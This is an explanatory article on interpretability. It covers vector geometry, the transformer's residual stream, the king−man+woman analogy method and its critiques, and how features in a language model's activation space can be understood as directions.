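# Features as directions in a language model's activation space, and how they differ from directions in word embeddings

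## Vectors, directions and activations: the background

A language model is a program that turns text into numbers and calculates from them which word is likely to come next. Along the way it produces many intermediate results, each a long list of numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these lists represent, and they often treat a property of the text, such as being in French, as a direction in the space of the lists. The idea appeared earlier in work on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers for single words. If you take the list for "king", subtract the one for "man" and add the one for "woman", the result is close to the list for "queen". Explanations of directions inside language models usually start from that example. The geometry is the same in both cases, but the lists inside a language model are produced differently and depend on all the text that came before.

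### The geometry

A vector is a list of numbers in a fixed order, such as (3, 4). This one can be drawn as an arrow from the origin to the point 3 across and 4 up. Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, by Pythagoras' theorem. Doubling both numbers gives (6, 8), an arrow twice as long that points in the same direction. That direction is usually written as the vector of length 1 that points the same way, here (0.6, 0.8). Vectors add number by number, so (3, 4) + (2, 1) = (5, 5).

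The dot product of two vectors is the number obtained by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. For (3, 4) and (2, 1), it is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. Doubling (2, 1) to (4, 2) doubles the dot product to 20 without changing the vector's direction, a length bias that Singh (2024) points out in *Natural Language Processing*. Dividing the dot product by both vectors' lengths removes this bias and gives the cosine of the angle between them. In the first example, the cosine is 10 / (5 × 2.24), or about 0.89, which corresponds to an angle of about 27 degrees. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, −1 means they point in opposite directions, and 0 means they are at right angles, or orthogonal. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3) are orthogonal because their dot product is 12 − 12 = 0.

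The projection of a vector onto a direction measures how far the vector extends along that direction. It equals the dot product of the vector with the vector of length 1 that points in that direction. For example, the projection of (2, 1) onto the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The vector (2, 1) is therefore the sum of a piece along that direction, 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), and a remainder at right angles to it, (0.8, −0.6).

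Adding a multiple of a direction to a vector changes the vector's projections predictably. Adding 3 × (0.6, 0.8) to (2, 1) gives (3.8, 3.4), and the projection onto (0.6, 0.8) rises by 3, from 2 to 5. The projection onto (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to (0.6, 0.8), stays at 1. The projection onto (1, 0), which is neither parallel nor at right angles to (0.6, 0.8), also rises, from 2 to 3.8.

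All of this also applies to vectors with thousands of entries. Nobody can draw them, but the formulas are the same except that the sums have more terms.

A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying a vector by a matrix means taking the vector's dot product with each column. If the columns are (3, 4) and (4, −3), the vector (2, 1) becomes (10, 5). Most of the arithmetic in a language model consists of such multiplications, so much of the model's arithmetic amounts to measuring how far vectors extend along particular directions.

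### One sentence through a transformer

The transformer is the standard design for large language models. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain it with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", in which *it* refers to the chicken. If *tired* were replaced with *wide*, *it* would refer to the road. A GPT-style model processes text from left to right. After processing the text up to and including *it*, the model scores every possible next token.

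A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to the online chapter *Transformers*. The model first looks up each token in its token embedding table, which has one row per vocabulary entry. That row is the token's starting vector (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Each row in GPT-3 holds 12,288 numbers, so the whole table holds about 618 million. The row for *it* is the same in every sentence. GPT-3 then adds a second vector that depends only on the token's position in the text.

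From here on, each token position has its own running vector, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) is the source of the name and of this way of looking at the model. The processing happens in a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3, and each layer contains an attention block followed by an MLP block. Each block takes the stream's current vector as input, computes a new vector of the same size and adds it to the stream. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the sum of the starting vector and all the block outputs so far, of which there are 192 by the end of GPT-3.

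Before each block, the model normalizes a copy of the vector by subtracting the average of the entries and dividing by their standard deviation. Ferrando and colleagues explain that the result always has a length equal to the square root of the number of entries, or about 111 for GPT-3. The model then scales and shifts each entry by learned amounts. Apart from that, the block receives only the direction of the centred vector, not its original length. Some models, including Llama 2, skip the subtraction and only rescale.

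The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens. It has several attention heads that run in parallel, each with its own matrices. At the token *it*, a head multiplies the stream's vector by one matrix to get a shorter vector, the query. The head uses two more matrices to compute a key and a value for every token so far, including *it*. Each token's score is the dot product of the query with that token's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in the key. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum.

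Suppose, with invented numbers and only three tokens, that *chicken* and *road* score 2 each and *because* scores 0. The weights are then about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The head adds up the value vectors in these proportions, multiplies the sum by a final matrix to bring it back to the size of the stream, and adds the result to the stream at *it*. Elhage and colleagues describe this as moving information from one token's stream to another's. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, *chicken* and *road* get the highest weights, which makes sense because *it* could still refer to either.

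**The MLP block.** MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, and many authors write "feed-forward block" for the same thing. It works on each token position separately. The block multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the size of the stream. Ferrando and colleagues reserve the word *neuron* for the numbers that come out of the non-linear function. Each neuron has an input vector *w* (a column of the first matrix) and an output vector *v* (a row of the second), and the whole block is a sum over its neurons:

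MLP(x) = g(x · w₁) v₁ + g(x · w₂) v₂ + …

The original transformer used ReLU as its function *g*, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Take a neuron with input vector (0.6, 0.8) and output vector (−1, 3). If the stream holds (2, 1), the dot product is 2 and the neuron adds 2 × (−1, 3) = (−2, 6). If the stream holds (−2, −1), the dot product is −2, ReLU turns it into 0 and the neuron adds nothing. Elhage and colleagues note that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. For GPT-3, that would mean 49,152 neurons in each layer. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use *neuron* differently in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, applying it to every number in a layer's activation vector.

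**The unembedding.** After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at *it* by the unembedding, a matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary. The score for *was* as the next token is the dot product of the final vector and the column for *was*. Softmax turns the 50,257 scores into probabilities, and the model draws a token from them. It then repeats the process with that token added to the text.

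Despite its name, the unembedding does not undo the embedding. Elhage and colleagues show this with a model that has no layers, which multiplies a token's embedding row directly by the unembedding. Returning the same token would not help this model predict the next one. The best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which, as *Obama* often follows *Barack*.

The stream is a sum of vectors, and the dot product with a sum equals the sum of the dot products. Ignoring normalization, the score of *was* is therefore the sum of one part from the starting vector, one from each attention head and one from each MLP block. A block that adds a vector pointing along the column for *was* raises that score.

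### Where researchers read off activation vectors

An activation vector, or hidden state, is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one token position in one input. Researchers can record these vectors at several places in the model, including the residual stream, the output of an attention head and the output of an MLP block (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). The activation space is the space of all possible vectors at one such place.

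Each vector in GPT-3's residual stream holds 12,288 numbers. For each token, the vector can be recorded at 97 points, once before the first layer and once after each of the 96 layers. If each of the eight words up to *it* is one token, that makes 776 vectors, or about 9.5 million numbers. According to Elhage and colleagues, residual streams range from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

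The axes of the residual stream have no special standing, so there is no good answer to what any single number in one of its vectors stands for, and a property of the text may lie along any direction. Elhage and colleagues observe that, leaving normalization aside, one could rotate the whole space and adjust every matrix that takes input from the stream or adds to it, and the model would behave exactly as before, although every number in the stream would be different. This doesn't hold for the neurons inside an MLP block, where the non-linear function acts on each number separately. A rotation there would change the result, so it can make sense to study a single axis.

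### Three vectors that share a name

Authors use the word *embedding* for three kinds of vector, and much confusion about directions starts there.

Word2vec-style embeddings give each word one fixed vector. Researchers train a shallow network to predict a word's neighbours from the word, or the word from its neighbours, and then keep the vectors it learns. Each vector typically has 100 to 300 numbers, according to the course slides *Gen AI for Sociology*. The word *bank* has the same vector whether it means a riverbank or a financial institution.

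Each row of a language model's token embedding table is also a fixed vector, so it resembles a word embedding. Beckmann and Queloz compare it to a basic, context-free definition of the token, enough for simple guesses such as *pie* after *apple*. But the rows represent tokens, and a rare word may have rows only for its pieces. Training also shapes the rows for a different purpose, which is to serve as input to the model's later layers.

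An activation vector deeper in the model belongs to a position in a particular text. In another of Jurafsky and Martin's sentences, someone walking along a pond notices a tree "along the bank". The starting vector for *bank* is the same as in a sentence about loans, but after some layers of attention the stream at that position can also hold information from *pond*. Jurafsky and Martin call the result a contextual embedding. Elhage and colleagues prefer to avoid the word, because they believe that the residual stream often sets aside part of its space for tokens other than the one at its own position. The vector at *it* in the chicken sentence, for instance, has to help predict *was*. Because the model works from left to right, at every layer the vector at *it* is the same whether the sentence continues with *tired* or *wide*.

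### What it means to say that a direction carries meaning

When researchers say that a direction in activation space carries meaning, they claim that the same direction corresponds to the same property of the input, called a feature, across many texts. In Barez and colleagues' formulation, the projection of an activation vector onto the direction approximately measures how strongly the feature is present, and adding a multiple of the direction to the vector changes the model's behaviour accordingly. For example, a model with two-number vectors might have (0.6, 0.8) as its direction for French. The vector (2, 1) would then have a projection of 2 onto that direction, and adding 3 × (0.6, 0.8) to the vector should make the model continue as if the text were more French. The general claim is called the linear representation hypothesis. The weak version is that some concepts have such directions,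 and the strong version is that all concepts do and that every activation vector is approximately a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature in the text.

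## Directions in word embeddings: what king minus man plus woman shows

Directions in a space of word embeddings usually come from subtracting one word's vector from another's. The offset from *man* to *woman* is the vector woman − man, and if the offset from *king* to *queen* points the same way, that shared direction can stand for gender. The evidence for this is weaker than many introductions suggest, partly because the standard test looks for the word closest to king − man + woman but excludes *king*, *man* and *woman* as answers, which makes success much easier.

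### How word2vec and GloVe learn their vectors

Word2vec slides a window over a large body of text and collects pairs of neighbouring words. With a window of two words on each side, the sentence "the old king left the throne" pairs *king* with *the*, *old*, *left* and *the* again. In the most common version, skip-gram with negative sampling, every word has one vector for when it is at the centre of the window and another, the context vector, for when it is a neighbour.

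For each real pair, the program also draws *k* random words as false neighbours. It takes the dot product of the centre word's vector with each context vector and uses the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), to convert the result into an estimate of the probability that the pair is real. Training adjusts the vectors so that real pairs score higher and false ones lower. After training, researchers usually keep the centre vectors and discard the context vectors. For *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, Levy and Goldberg (2014) trained vectors of 600 numbers for 189,533 words on 1.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with 15 random words per real pair.

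It is possible to work out which dot product this training aims for. Let p(w, c) be the share of real pairs that consist of word *w* and neighbour *c*, and let p(w) and p(c) be the shares of the two words alone. If the program draws its random words in proportion to their frequency, it sees the same pair as a false one k · p(w) · p(c) times for every p(w, c) times that it sees it as a real one. The best estimate of the probability that the pair is real is then p(w, c) / (p(w, c) + k · p(w) · p(c)). The logistic function gives exactly this value when

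w · c = log [ p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c)) ] − log k

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words. It is 0 if they occur together as often as chance would predict, and log 4, or about 1.39, if they occur together four times as often as that. So word2vec in effect compresses a large table of PMI values, with a row for every word and a column for every neighbour, into much shorter vectors whose dot products approximate the entries.

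The approximation is rough. Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, trained word2vec on 100 million characters of Wikipedia and compared each word's vector with one they calculated directly from the PMI table. The correlation between the two averaged 0.64 for the 10,000 most frequent words.

GloVe, the other widely used method, counts first and fits vectors afterwards. The interactive article *Steering Word Embeddings* gives its target as

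wᵢ · wⱼ + bᵢ + bⱼ ≈ log Xᵢⱼ

where Xᵢⱼ is the number of times that words *i* and *j* occur near each other. The numbers bᵢ and bⱼ allow for how common each word is. Without them, a word like *the*, which occurs near everything, would need a very long vector.

### The offset method and its first test

*Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) made the arithmetic famous. Its vectors came from a recurrent neural network, an older kind of language model that processes text one word at a time, and not from word2vec. They trained the network on 320 million words of broadcast news and used its input-layer weights, which give each of about 82,000 words one fixed vector, much as a transformer's token embedding table does for tokens.

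*Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (2013) answered "man is to woman as king is to what?" by scaling all word vectors to length 1, computing king − man + woman, and choosing the word whose vector had the highest cosine with the result. The paper tested this offset method on 8,000 questions about grammatical forms, such as "see is to saw as return is to what?". Its best vectors, which combined several networks and had 1,600 numbers each, got 39.6% of the questions right, with 62.2% for verbs, 29.2% for nouns and 23.9% for adjectives. The best vectors from latent semantic analysis, an older way of compressing word counts, got 16.5%, and guessing would get a small fraction of a percent.

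None of the 8,000 questions was about gender, so the *king* and *queen* example did not contribute to the score. Mikolov and colleagues tested relations of meaning with a different task, in which a program ranks word pairs by how well they fit a relation. For example, the program scores how well *dish* and *bowl* match *clothing* and *shirt*. Over 69 relations, the average rank correlation with the correct order was 0.275, which is weak but higher than the 0.230 of the best earlier system.

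### The rule that bars the question words

Suppose that word vectors had only two numbers, the first for something like status and the second for gender:

- man = (1, 0.2)
- woman = (1, −0.2)
- king = (5, 0.8)
- queen = (5, −0.8)

Then king − man + woman = (5, 0.4). The cosine of this vector is 0.997 with *king*, 0.993 with *man*, 0.972 with *queen* and 0.962 with *woman*, so *king* is the nearest word and *queen* is third. The method returns *queen* because an extra rule excludes *king*, *man* and *woman* as answers.

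In this example, the offset from *man* to *woman* is exactly parallel to the offset from *king* to *queen*, but the first has length 0.4 and the second has length 1.6. Adding the first offset to *king* therefore covers only a quarter of the distance to *queen*. Because the vectors for *king* and *queen* have equal length, the sum would have to be more than halfway to *queen* to be nearer to it than to *king*. Scaling all four vectors to length 1 first, as Mikolov and colleagues did, changes the sum to about (0.99, −0.23). The nearest word is then *woman*, with *queen* second, so the example still needs the rule that excludes the input words.

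Mikolov and colleagues do not mention the rule in their paper, but Levy and Goldberg include it in their definition of the method. Linzen measured its effect in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (2016), using word2vec vectors and the Google analogy test, a standard set of 19,544 questions about 14 relations. When he allowed every word as an answer, including the words in the question, the nearest word to the sum was the starting word, here *king*, in 93% of cases. It was the word in the place of *woman* in another 5%, and some other word, whether right or wrong, in the remaining 2% or so.

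Linzen also tested how much of the score with the rule in place comes from the offset. In one of his three sets of vectors, the offset method got 60% of the answers right, while ignoring *man* and *woman* and returning the nearest neighbour of *king* got about 24%. For plural nouns this shortcut reached 70%, because the nearest neighbour of a singular noun is often its own plural. Even subtracting the offset instead of adding it got 45% of the plurals right. A consistent offset should work equally well in both directions, but accuracy on American cities and their states fell from 69% to 17% when the question asked for the city instead of the state.

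Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, repeated the unrestricted test with GloVe and a broader set of questions. The starting word was again the most frequent answer. They concluded that the offset usually moves the vector too little to reach another word, so the method in effect searches only near the starting word. They also found that excluding the question's words from the possible answers sometimes rules out the correct one. For example, the answer to "snow is to white as sugar is to what?" is *white*.

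Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, accept that the starting word is usually closest to the result, but reject the explanation that offsets are too short. In their measurements, offsets for the same relation had similar lengths, and were about as long as the word vectors. The problem is that the offsets don't agree closely enough in direction. If the vectors for *king* and *queen* are equally long, and the offset from *man* to *woman* is as long as the one from *king* to *queen*, the result is closer to *queen* than to *king* only when the cosine between the offsets is more than 0.5. For the word2vec vectors they tested, the average cosine was only 0.295 even for the best group of relations. My toy example therefore gets the right outcome, but for a different reason from the usual one in real embeddings.

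The rule that bars input words as answers has mattered most in studies of social bias. According to *Steering Word Embeddings*, the nearest neighbour of doctor − man + woman in a set of GloVe vectors is *nurse*, but it becomes *physician* after the paper's method removes ten gender directions. If *man* and *woman* are among the ten pairs that define those directions, removing them makes the two words coincide. The sum is then *doctor*, and *physician* can be the answer only because the rule bars *doctor*. The title of *Fair Is Better than Sensational: Man Is to Doctor as Woman Is to Doctor* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2020) includes the answer that the rule excludes. Fournier and colleagues report that this paper argued the analogy test is an inadequate tool for studying bias. *Sentence Analogies* (2020) also warns that the rule greatly improves scores but may bias the results, and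 it gives scores with and without the rule.

### Which relations the method can recover

A single accuracy figure also hides large differences between relations. About a quarter of the questions in the Google test (5,030) concern capitals and their countries, which are easy. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka therefore built a more balanced test, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), presented in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (2016). It has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, which combine into nearly 100,000 questions. Ten relations concern inflection (*follow* and *followed*), ten derivation (*usual* and *usually*), ten knowledge of the world (*Athens* and *Greece*) and ten word meaning (*sofa* and *couch*).

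Gladkova and colleagues trained GloVe vectors that got 80.4% on the Google test and 28.5% on BATS. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) cite a similar drop, from a reported 75% to under 30%, as evidence that claims about linear structure depend on the vectors, the test and the relation.

Gladkova and colleagues also tested vectors made by compressing a PMI table directly. With a window of three words, these got 77% of the capitals and 71% of the regular plurals right, but only 16% of the exact synonyms and none of the animal shelters (*fox* and *den*). They got 25% of pairs like *actor* and *actress*, which differ by gender as *king* and *queen* do. Levy and Goldberg's word2vec vectors did better on gender. With a modified scoring formula, they got 76% of the family and gender questions in the Google test right, but only 15% of the questions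 about countries and currencies.

Word vectors can contain information about a relation even when the offset method scores low on it. Rogers and colleagues cite earlier work in which a method trained on examples of a relation recovered some relations that the offset method missed. The vectors encoded those relations, but not as one constant offset.

### How parallel the offsets are

Levy and Goldberg tried a more direct test that compares the offsets themselves. They chose the word whose offset from *king* had the highest cosine with woman − man, regardless of how far away the word was. Accuracy on the Google test fell from 62.7% to 14.5%. They explain that this search tends to find feminine words that need not be royal. Using direction alone did raise accuracy, from 38.5% to 44.8%, when the task was to rank pairs of words that were already related, so that distance mattered less.

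Fournier and colleagues show algebraically why the usual score says so little about direction. Leaving lengths aside, the score of *queen* is the sum of three dot products:

king · queen + (woman − man) · (queen − king) + (woman − man) · king

Only the second term measures whether the offsets agree. The first measures how similar *king* and *queen* are, and in their data it was by far the largest. The third is the same for every candidate answer.

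Offsets can be parallel even when they don't capture the relation between the words in each pair. If all countries lie in one region of the space and all capitals in another, any offset from a country to a capital points roughly the same way. The offset from France to Beijing would be nearly parallel to the offset from China to Paris, although neither city is the country's capital. To separate this effect from a real capital-of direction, Fournier and colleagues shuffled the pairs within each relation and compared the cosines between offsets before and after. Their pairing score is the probability that two correct offsets have a higher cosine than two shuffled ones, so 0.5 means no better than chance.

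The table gives their BATS results for word2vec vectors trained on Google News.

| Type of relation | Accuracy with the rule | Accuracy without the rule | Average cosine of correct offsets | Average cosine of shuffled offsets | Pairing score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Inflection | 68.6% | 9.9% | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derivation | 15.8% | 0.5% | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| World knowledge | 19.8% | 20.3% | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
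| Word meaning | 6.3% | 0.6% | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

For inflection, the correct offsets are clearly more parallel than the shuffled ones, though their cosine of 0.295 is still an angle of about 73 degrees. For world knowledge, shuffling hardly changes the cosine, so most of the apparent agreement comes from countries and capitals forming separate groups. Accuracy in this row is slightly higher without the rule, probably because several of its relations include questions like the one about snow and sugar.

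Fournier and colleagues also tested GPT-2's token embedding table. With the rule, it scored 11.9% on inflection but 35.9% on derivation, more than twice word2vec's score. Which relations are easy and which are hard therefore depends on the kind of fixed vector, even before anyone applies the arithmetic to activation vectors.

Averaging many offsets gives a steadier direction than any single pair. If 50 offsets have an average cosine of 0.295 with one another, their average cosine with the mean direction is about 0.56, according to a formula from Fournier and colleagues. Some of that gain is automatic, because each offset is part of the mean. Even if the 50 offsets had an average cosine of 0 with one another, their average cosine with the mean direction would be about 0.14.

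### Why offsets can line up at all

The weak but real agreement needs an explanation, and the most common one starts from co-occurrence. *King* and *queen* both occur near words like *throne*, and they differ mainly in gendered contexts, as *man* and *woman* do. The PMI formula makes this precise. Subtracting the PMI of *queen* with some neighbour *c* from that of *king* with the same neighbour cancels the overall frequency of *c* and leaves

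PMI(king, c) − PMI(queen, c) = log [ p(c | king) / p(c | queen) ]

where p(c | king) is the probability that a neighbour of *king* is *c*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *he* makes up 4% of the neighbours of *king*, 1% for *queen*, 8% for *man* and 2% for *woman*. *He* is then four times as common near *king* as near *queen*, and four times as common near *man* as near *woman*, so the difference in PMI is log 4, or about 1.39, for both pairs. *Throne* might make up 3% of the neighbours of both *king* and *queen*, and 0.01% for both *man* and *woman*, so the difference is 0 for both pairs. If the ratios match for every neighbour, the *king* row minus the *queen* row in the PMI table equals the *man* row minus the *woman* row.

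The same then holds for the short vectors under two further assumptions. The first is that their dot products match the PMI values, apart from the constant log k, which cancels in the subtraction, so king − queen and man − woman have the same dot product with every context vector. The second is that the context vectors span the whole space, meaning that no direction is at right angles to all of them. King − queen and man − woman must then be equal, so king − man + woman = queen. The argument for GloVe is similar, provided that the numbers bᵢ fully absorb differences in word frequency.

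Real text meets the first condition only roughly. In Levy and Goldberg's data, the three neighbours most strongly associated with *king* are parts of monarchs' names, such as *Tut* directly after *king*. *Tut* presumably follows *king* far more often than *queen*, while nothing similar separates *man* from *woman*. Each such neighbour makes the two offsets differ more.

If co-occurrence produces the pattern, the neural network should not be necessary. Levy and Goldberg tested this by filling vectors directly with PMI values, replacing negative values with 0. Each vector had about four entries for every word in the vocabulary, one for each position in a window of two words on either side. With the usual offset method, these vectors scored 45.1% on the Google test, compared with 62.7% for word2vec. The gap disappeared when Levy and Goldberg changed the scoring formula.

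For vectors of length 1, the offset method picks the word with the highest value of

cos(x, king) − cos(x, man) + cos(x, woman)

One large cosine can dominate this sum. When the analogy was "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", both kinds of vector gave *Mosul* instead of *Iraq*, because *Mosul* is so similar to *Baghdad*. Levy and Goldberg instead multiplied the two positive terms and divided by the negative one, which gives small differences more influence. With this formula, the direct PMI vectors scored 68.2% and word2vec scored 66.7%. They concluded that word2vec preserves regularities already present in the counts. This supports the co-occurrence account, but the scores also depend on the rule and on similarity between words, so they cannot show how closely the ratios match.

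Several researchers have tried to prove more, but their proofs also depend on assumptions. Fournier and Dunbar review three of these proofs, including one by Arora and colleagues (2016), whose geometrical explanation requires word vectors to be spread uniformly through the space. Another, by Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), links PMI to the lengths of word vectors but requires the four words of an analogy to lie in one plane, as the corners of a parallelogram do. Fournier and Dunbar consider this unlikely because real offsets are far from parallel.

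According to Allen and Hospedales (2019), the analogy works if *king* and *woman* together have the same typical neighbours as *man* and *queen* together, so that each pair paraphrases the other. They split the error in king − man + woman = queen into one part that measures how far this paraphrase fails and others that measure statistical dependence among the words. They also assumed that a linear map takes the rows of the PMI table to the word vectors. Fournier and Dunbar judged that the map might be linear enough, but the paraphrases did poorly in their test. Only 16% of the BATS word pairs they needed ever occurred together within a window of five words, yet vectors trained with the same window had normal analogy scores.

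For the cases they could measure, Fournier and Dunbar ranked all pairs of the 10,000 most frequent words by how closely they paraphrased one side of the analogy. The pair predicted by the theory should have ranked near the top, but its average rank was in the millions for almost every relation. They conclude that paraphrase does not explain why the analogies succeed. They also argue that the weak agreement in direction still needs an explanation, and that the test score is the wrong thing to explain because it mixes direction with similarity between words.

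## What it means for a feature to be a direction

A language model's direction for French is a vector that represents a feature. The feature is a function that takes a text and returns a number, say 0 for a text without any French and higher numbers for texts that are more clearly French. The model adds the vector to its activation in proportion to that number. The function can be very complicated, since recognizing French takes knowledge of thousands of words. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) stresses that features are almost certainly non-linear functions of the input. Only the step from the features' values to the activation vector is linear.

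Barez and colleagues instead call the property a concept and keep *feature* for the structure in activation space that corresponds to it, which may be a direction or something more complex. Finding one such structure doesn't rule out others. For example, a direction in the residual stream may steer a model towards or away from refusing requests, while other layers and components represent refusal in other ways.

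### Three attempts to define a feature

Defining a feature as a function of the input does not specify which functions count as features. Elhage and colleagues consider three answers and find a fault in each.

If every function of the input counts as a feature, then *cat* and *car* are features of an image, but so are *cat + car* and *cat − car*, which look more like mixtures of features. This definition also doesn't account for why separately trained networks repeatedly develop the same features.

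A narrower definition limits features to properties that people understand. It fits most of the published examples, such as curves in images and the difference between singular and plural nouns. But AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on a chemical structure that chemists have not yet discovered. Under this definition, that structure would not be a feature until somebody understood it.

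Elhage and colleagues had in mind a definition of a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Curves qualify because neurons that detect them appear in many image models. They admit that the definition is slightly circular, since it defines what networks represent by what larger networks represent, and they don't commit to it.

Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, points out that the neuron definition relies on the assumptions that the world divides into definite properties and that a large enough network would give each of them its own direction. He doubts that such a natural division exists. A network might have one feature for dogs, separate features for greyhounds and other breeds, or both, and it's hard to see why any one of these would be the right set of features.

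Smith also describes variables that are hard to understand as properties of the input, such as a counter that records how often some internal procedure has run. The counter's value is a function of the input, like everything the network computes, but looking at the texts for which it is high would probably not reveal what it counts.

### The additive formula

For one place in a model, the idea that features are directions amounts to this formula:

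activation = baseline + value₁ × direction₁ + value₂ × direction₂ + …

The baseline is the activation vector when every feature is 0. Elhage and colleagues leave it out, but Chris Olah mentions in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that a bias, which is a constant vector a layer adds regardless of its input, can shift the zero point of all features.

Suppose that a model with two-number vectors has (0.6, 0.8) as its direction for French and (−0.8, 0.6) as its direction for formal language, and that the baseline is (0, 0). For a text with a French value of 2 and a formality value of 3, the activation is

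2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 3 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (1.2, 1.6) + (−2.4, 1.8) = (−1.2, 3.4)

Neither number in this vector gives the value of a feature. A text with the values 6 and 6 would have the same first number, −1.2, and a text with the values 3.5 and 1 would have the same second number, 3.4. The dot products recover both values:

- French: −1.2 × 0.6 + 3.4 × 0.8 = 2
- Formality: −1.2 × (−0.8) + 3.4 × 0.6 = 3

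If the baseline were (1, 1), the activation would be (−0.2, 4.4) and the dot products would be 3.4 and 2.8. For every text, the French reading would be 1.4 too high and the formality reading 0.2 too low. Subtracting one activation from another cancels the baseline, so differences between texts would still be correct.

The dot products give the exact values because the two directions have length 1 and are at right angles. If the direction for formality were (1, 0), the same text would have the activation (4.2, 1.6). Its dot product with the French direction would then be 3.8 instead of the true value of 2, because formality would add 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. When directions overlap like this, a probe, the vector that researchers use to read a feature, may have to point in a different direction from the feature. A model that stores more features than it has dimensions can't avoid some of this interference.

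The formula is trivially true of any single activation vector. For example, (−1.2, 3.4) equals −1.2 × (1, 0) + 3.4 × (0, 1), and it can also be written as a weighted sum of any other two directions that aren't parallel. The formula is informative only if the directions stay the same from text to text while the values vary with properties of the text. Elhage and colleagues also require that the meaning of one feature not depend on the values of the others, which they call decomposability. If a value of 2 meant French in formal texts and Spanish in informal ones, nobody could interpret it without knowing the rest of the vector.

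Even then, different sets of features can fit the same formula. Smith gives the example of a model that represents three shapes in three colours. Six directions are enough if the model represents a red square as red + square. But the model could also give each of the nine combinations its own direction, and its activations would still be sums of features times directions. Elhage and colleagues note that whether a representation is linear depends on what we count as a feature.

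In the six-direction design, red square − blue square and red circle − blue circle both equal red − blue, as in a perfect word analogy. In the nine-direction design, where all the directions are at right angles to one another, these two offsets are also at right angles. Yet a dot product can detect red in both designs. If all directions have length 1, the sum of the nine-direction design's three directions for red shapes has a dot product of 1 with every red shape and 0 with every other shape. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, similarly warns that a linear probe can predict red from a code that shouldn't be understood as having a red feature.

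### Why a feature need not be a neuron

A feature with its own neuron is a special case of the formula. If the direction for French were (1, 0) and every other direction had 0 as its first entry, the first number alone would give the value for French. Researchers have found neurons like this in image models, including the curve detectors in the early layers of InceptionV1. They seem to be rare in large language models, according to Elhage and colleagues, and there is no reason to expect them in some parts of a transformer.

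Where the next step is only a matrix multiplication, the choice of coordinates is arbitrary. Suppose that a layer produces the vector *x* and that the model then multiplies it by the matrix *W*. Take any matrix *M* whose effect another matrix, M⁻¹, can undo. If the layer produces xM instead, and M⁻¹W replaces *W*, the result is

(xM)(M⁻¹W) = xW

The activations are different, but the model's output is identical for every input.

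In the two-number example, let the columns of *M* be the directions for French and formality. The activation (−1.2, 3.4) becomes (2, 3). Suppose the next layer in the original model takes the dot product of the activation with (3, 1), which is −3.6 + 3.4 = −0.2. Multiplying by M⁻¹ turns (3, 1) into (2.6, −1.8), and the new dot product is 5.2 − 5.4 = −0.2. The two models always produce the same outputs, although only the new model has one number for French and another for formality.

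Elhage and colleagues call a basis, or set of axes, non-privileged when nothing in the model's design makes its axes special. Word embeddings also have a non-privileged basis, so researchers look for a gender direction by subtracting the vector for *man* from the vector for *woman*, and don't expect to find gender in a single number such as the 57th.

The choice of axes matters when a model applies a function to each number separately. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with 0, so it turns (−1.2, 3.4) into (0, 3.4), which is (2.72, 2.04) in the new coordinates. But if the model switches to the new coordinates before it applies ReLU, the activation is (2, 3), and ReLU leaves it unchanged because both numbers are positive. The two models compute different things, so the basis is privileged.

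Going through GPT-3's design in the same way gives these answers:

| Part of the model | Special axes? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, including the starting vectors | No | Apart from normalization, every block begins by multiplying the vector by a matrix |
| Queries and keys of an attention head | No | Only their dot products matter, and these stay the same if both rotate together |
| Values of an attention head | No | The head averages them and multiplies the result by a matrix |
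| Neurons inside an MLP block | Yes | The non-linear function acts on each number separately |
| Output of an MLP block | No | The block adds it to the residual stream |
| Scores for the next token | Yes | Each number belongs to one token in the vocabulary |

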